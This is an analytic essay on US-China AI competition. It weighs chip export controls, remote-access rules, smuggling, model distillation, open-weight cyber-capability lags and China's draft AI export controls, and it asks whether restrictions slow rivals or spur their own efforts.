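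The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department partly loosened the controls by agreeing to consider licences case by case for some less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could rent American computing power in other countries, because the rules on physical exports did not cover remote use. The department closed this gap on 16 November with a rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

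A researcher who dated the restriction from October 2022 would therefore treat some Chinese companies as cut off even though they were renting chips in Malaysia. If their progress hardly slowed, that might be because they never lost access. The November rule could provide a better test, but it is only weeks old.

Smuggling causes the same problem. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. A headline shown with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China linked to Alice Huang, a businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed. That is a large amount for one network, but it may include lawful sales, and it can't show how much smuggling there is in total. The extra price that Chinese buyers pay for a smuggled chip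 would be a better measure of how tight the controls are, because it directly shows how much the controls raise the cost of effort.

Spending on self-reliance is easier to observe than smuggling but no easier to interpret. China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024, after the 2022 controls. But the amount raised had already grown by 47 per cent between the first two rounds, and the same growth again would have brought the third to about 300 billion. On that crude assumption, the controls could account for only about 44 billion yuan. The second round may also have been partly a response to restrictions, because it came months after Washington restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. These totals also count money raised rather than money spent, and leave out what companies and local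 governments invest.

### Copying through hosted access

Chinese companies have also used American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. In a joint US advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies get around regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations" and switch to another route when an American company blocks one. The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost.

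If this is right, distillation keeps the background rate and the productivity of Chinese effort higher than chip controls alone would suggest. It also makes the response to a rival's effort harder to estimate. When American companies release a better model, Chinese companies have a better model to copy, so their progress may speed up even if they spend no more than before.

The agencies want to protect American companies, and parts of their account are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. The claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot would have had to work very fast. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July,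 and Moonshot was exhibiting Kimi K3 by 18 July.

China's commerce ministry rejects this account of the country's progress. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a spokesperson credits long-term basic research and sustained investment, and objects to recent US sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. Both explanations could be true, since a company needs skilled researchers and a lot of computing power to make good use of another model's outputs.

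### How far behind the followers are

The closest thing to a measured acquisition rate is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. The cyber lag of four to seven months cited earlier comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The four-to-seven-month range depends partly on the test. On 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it matched one released almost seven months before it.

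The lag also varies with the model and the evaluator. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but did worse in the simulated attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model on a wider set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a lag of four to eight months from outside data. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American frontier.

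Using the midpoint of each AISI range, we estimate that the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 over roughly 13 months. Open-weight developers therefore made about 15.5 months of frontier progress in that time, about a fifth faster than the leaders had made the same progress. But the two ranges overlap, so the lag may have changed by less than 2.5 months.

Lags of this kind leave out capabilities that nobody has matched yet, so they will look too short whenever the leader has just pulled ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat them. On CAISI's test of building working attacks on software, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

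Newer Chinese models have done better on general tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on one broad index in July 2026, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on harder cyber tests, as the earlier comparison with American models showed. A single figure for the US-China gap is therefore not very useful for estimating how long a state would wait for a particular capability.

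Price also affects whether a substitute is adequate. AISI estimates that a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A state that can run a weaker model many times for the same money may not be as far behind in practice as the lag implies.

### What access was worth

Data on access itself come from Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic's terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia throughout. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software flaws up to October 2026 to compare 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms that did not.

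Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many serious flaws, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, largely because firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. Mosk finds no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. The extra disclosures did not appear to help attackers, but the evidence that they prevented attacks is weaker.

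In the a, b, d model, these results bear on the payoffs rather than the responses. They suggest that holding a capability others lack brings a defensive gain within months. They also show an unexpected benefit for those without access. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, had to compete with Mythos Preview in the code of firms with access. Those who had worked only on that code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. More of them also received credit for flaws in Chinese products, so Chinese firms, which the restriction left without the model, seem to have gained some help from these researchers.

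The comparison has weaknesses, since Anthropic chose the firms and China has stricter rules on disclosing flaws, though Mosk finds no sign that those rules or their enforcement changed around the launch. He also tries comparing with large firms outside China, but that comparison has to end in May because Anthropic widened access then. Neither comparison shows whether Chinese firms or the Chinese state put more effort into building an equivalent model. Any such increase would probably take longer to appear than the six months the data cover.

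### China's own restrictions

Several of China's measures to keep AI technology at home came before the American licence order of June 2026. In April China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders, and in early June it tightened the rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. These talks took place in the month before the 8 July report, so they overlapped with the American order and may have been partly a response to it, but China was already tightening its controls.

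On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), the draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 additions to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one, including technologies in chips, solar power and biomedicine.

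The draft does not cover foreign users who reach a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public and would give open-source exports a simpler licensing process. The June order in the United States did nearly the opposite by cutting off hosted access. China's approach would let its companies keep foreign customers while the government controls who can hold a copy of the model.

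For other states, the loss of future Chinese weights could matter more than the loss of American hosted models. Much of the background rate in the earlier examples came from open releases, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. If the final rules discouraged such releases, states that rely on them would have a lower background rate and more reason to spend on their own models. This would affect the United States less because its companies already lead. After the June order, a state that had planned to use Chinese weights as a reserve may doubt both the United States and China as suppliers.

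The two governments have continued to respond to each other's measures. Days after China published its draft, its commerce ministry protested against an American order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry threatens countermeasures if the United States keeps the November rule. These responses concern restrictions rather than acquisition effort, and researchers who combined the two could mistake a trade dispute for a faster technology race.

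### Does restriction slow rivals or spur them?

One piece of evidence that restrictions slow rivals is the continued American lead. Four years after the first broad chip controls, US companies still have the best models, and according to AsiaOne's report, the controls have helped keep them there. Chinese companies have talented researchers, strong state support and a large home market, so a shortage of chips is a plausible reason they remain behind. They would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if Chinese ones were just as good. The simulation by Ma and colleagues also suggests that extra research would not fully compensate for the shortage.

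The narrowing lag counts against this argument. Its defenders can reply that distillation, smuggling and remote access weakened the controls, and that the lag would have narrowed faster without the controls. That may be true, but the same reply could excuse almost any failure. To test the argument, one would have to predict how much the lag should grow once the November rule takes effect.

The direct evidence on effort favors the view that restrictions spur rivals. Firms affected by the 2007 rule did more research, and their suppliers began to patent in the technologies it covered. AI companies seem to have adapted as well. DW reports that Chinese firms facing chip controls concentrated on open models built with "good enough" technology, and that China's lag shrank from as much as five years to a few months. A company that cannot buy the best chips has more reason to find methods that need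 fewer of them, and it keeps those methods if the controls end.

But cheaper training methods would be valuable even without controls, and American companies look for them too. The earlier objection that the gap might have narrowed anyway also applies here. Answering it would require a comparison group like the one in the 2007 study, but no country comparable to China kept full access to American chips.

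| Observation | If restriction mainly slows rivals | If restriction mainly spurs rivals |
|---|---|---|
| US companies still lead | Chinese companies lack computing power | Their extra effort needs more time to pay off |
| The cyber lag of open-weight models has narrowed | Copying and evasion offset part of the controls | Developers learned to do more with fewer chips |
| Companies distil models and smuggle chips | Domestic substitutes are not good enough | Extra effort goes first to the cheapest routes |
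| Research and patents rose after the 2007 rule | The increase replaced only part of what firms lost | New domestic suppliers will end the dependence |

Both explanations can account for every row, partly because effort can rise while the acquisition rate falls. They differ more over timing. A chip shortage affects the next model immediately, while chips take years to design and manufacture at scale. A control could therefore delay the capabilities of the next year or two and bring forward those of the next decade. The slowing argument seems stronger in the short run and the spurring argument in the long run, since the response to the 2007 rule was still growing years later. But the long-run claim depends on Chinese chipmakers catching up with a frontier that is also advancing.

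The January 2026 loosening might eventually help to show whether the controls were slowing China or mainly spurring it. If they were slowing it, more foreign chips should shorten the lag. If they were mainly spurring it, Chinese companies should now put less into domestic chips, and progress might later suffer. GLM-5.2's shorter lag in June is weak evidence either way, because companies had only five months to obtain licences, install the chips and train models on them.

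### Evidence on responses to a rival

There is little evidence on how states respond to a rival's effort. Liu, Mosk and others in this field measure what happens to firms that lose or gain access, and Ma and colleagues model research by private companies, so none of them estimates how one government's effort changes when another's does.

Reactions to Mythos Preview suggest that efforts may be complements for cyber capabilities. According to AsiaOne, concern about such models has prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. The Straits Times reports that officials feared Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, a harm that corresponds to the left-behind loss in the a, b, d model. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos, but his company sells security products to the government, so he would benefit from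 such a programme. China had no access to Mythos, and its companies might have made less effort to copy a model they could rent. The reaction therefore combines the response to a rival with the response to restricted access.

The American reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, is a cleaner case because the United States did not depend on Soviet rockets and lost no access to them. Within a year it had founded both NASA and the research agency now called DARPA. The episode shows that a rival's success can provoke a large effort, but it cannot show how much effort would follow a smaller success, or whether a state far behind would react the same way. The arms race studies discussed earlier cover more countries and years, but they found few stable responses.

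Research on smaller states mostly concerns restriction. Liu and colleagues cite Juhász (2018), who found that a trade blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French producers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry. They also cite Alfaro and colleagues (2025) on how China's 2010 cuts to rare earth exports spurred innovation and new supply around the world, and Nigmatulina (2021), who found that sanctions after 2014 benefited the Russian firms they targeted because the government subsidised those firms. An AI company's success under sanctions may likewise reflect taxpayer subsidies rather than better technology.

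Researchers could also estimate the response to a rival by studying third states. The 2022 chip controls slowed China's access but left India's unchanged, and India regards China as a rival. If Indian effort fell relative to that of similar countries without such a rivalry, this would suggest that the two countries' efforts are complements, while a rise would suggest substitutes. India approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024, but ChatGPT had appeared within two months of the first controls and given almost every government a reason to spend more on AI. The comparison countries would therefore have to be ones that ChatGPT's release affected as much as it affected India.
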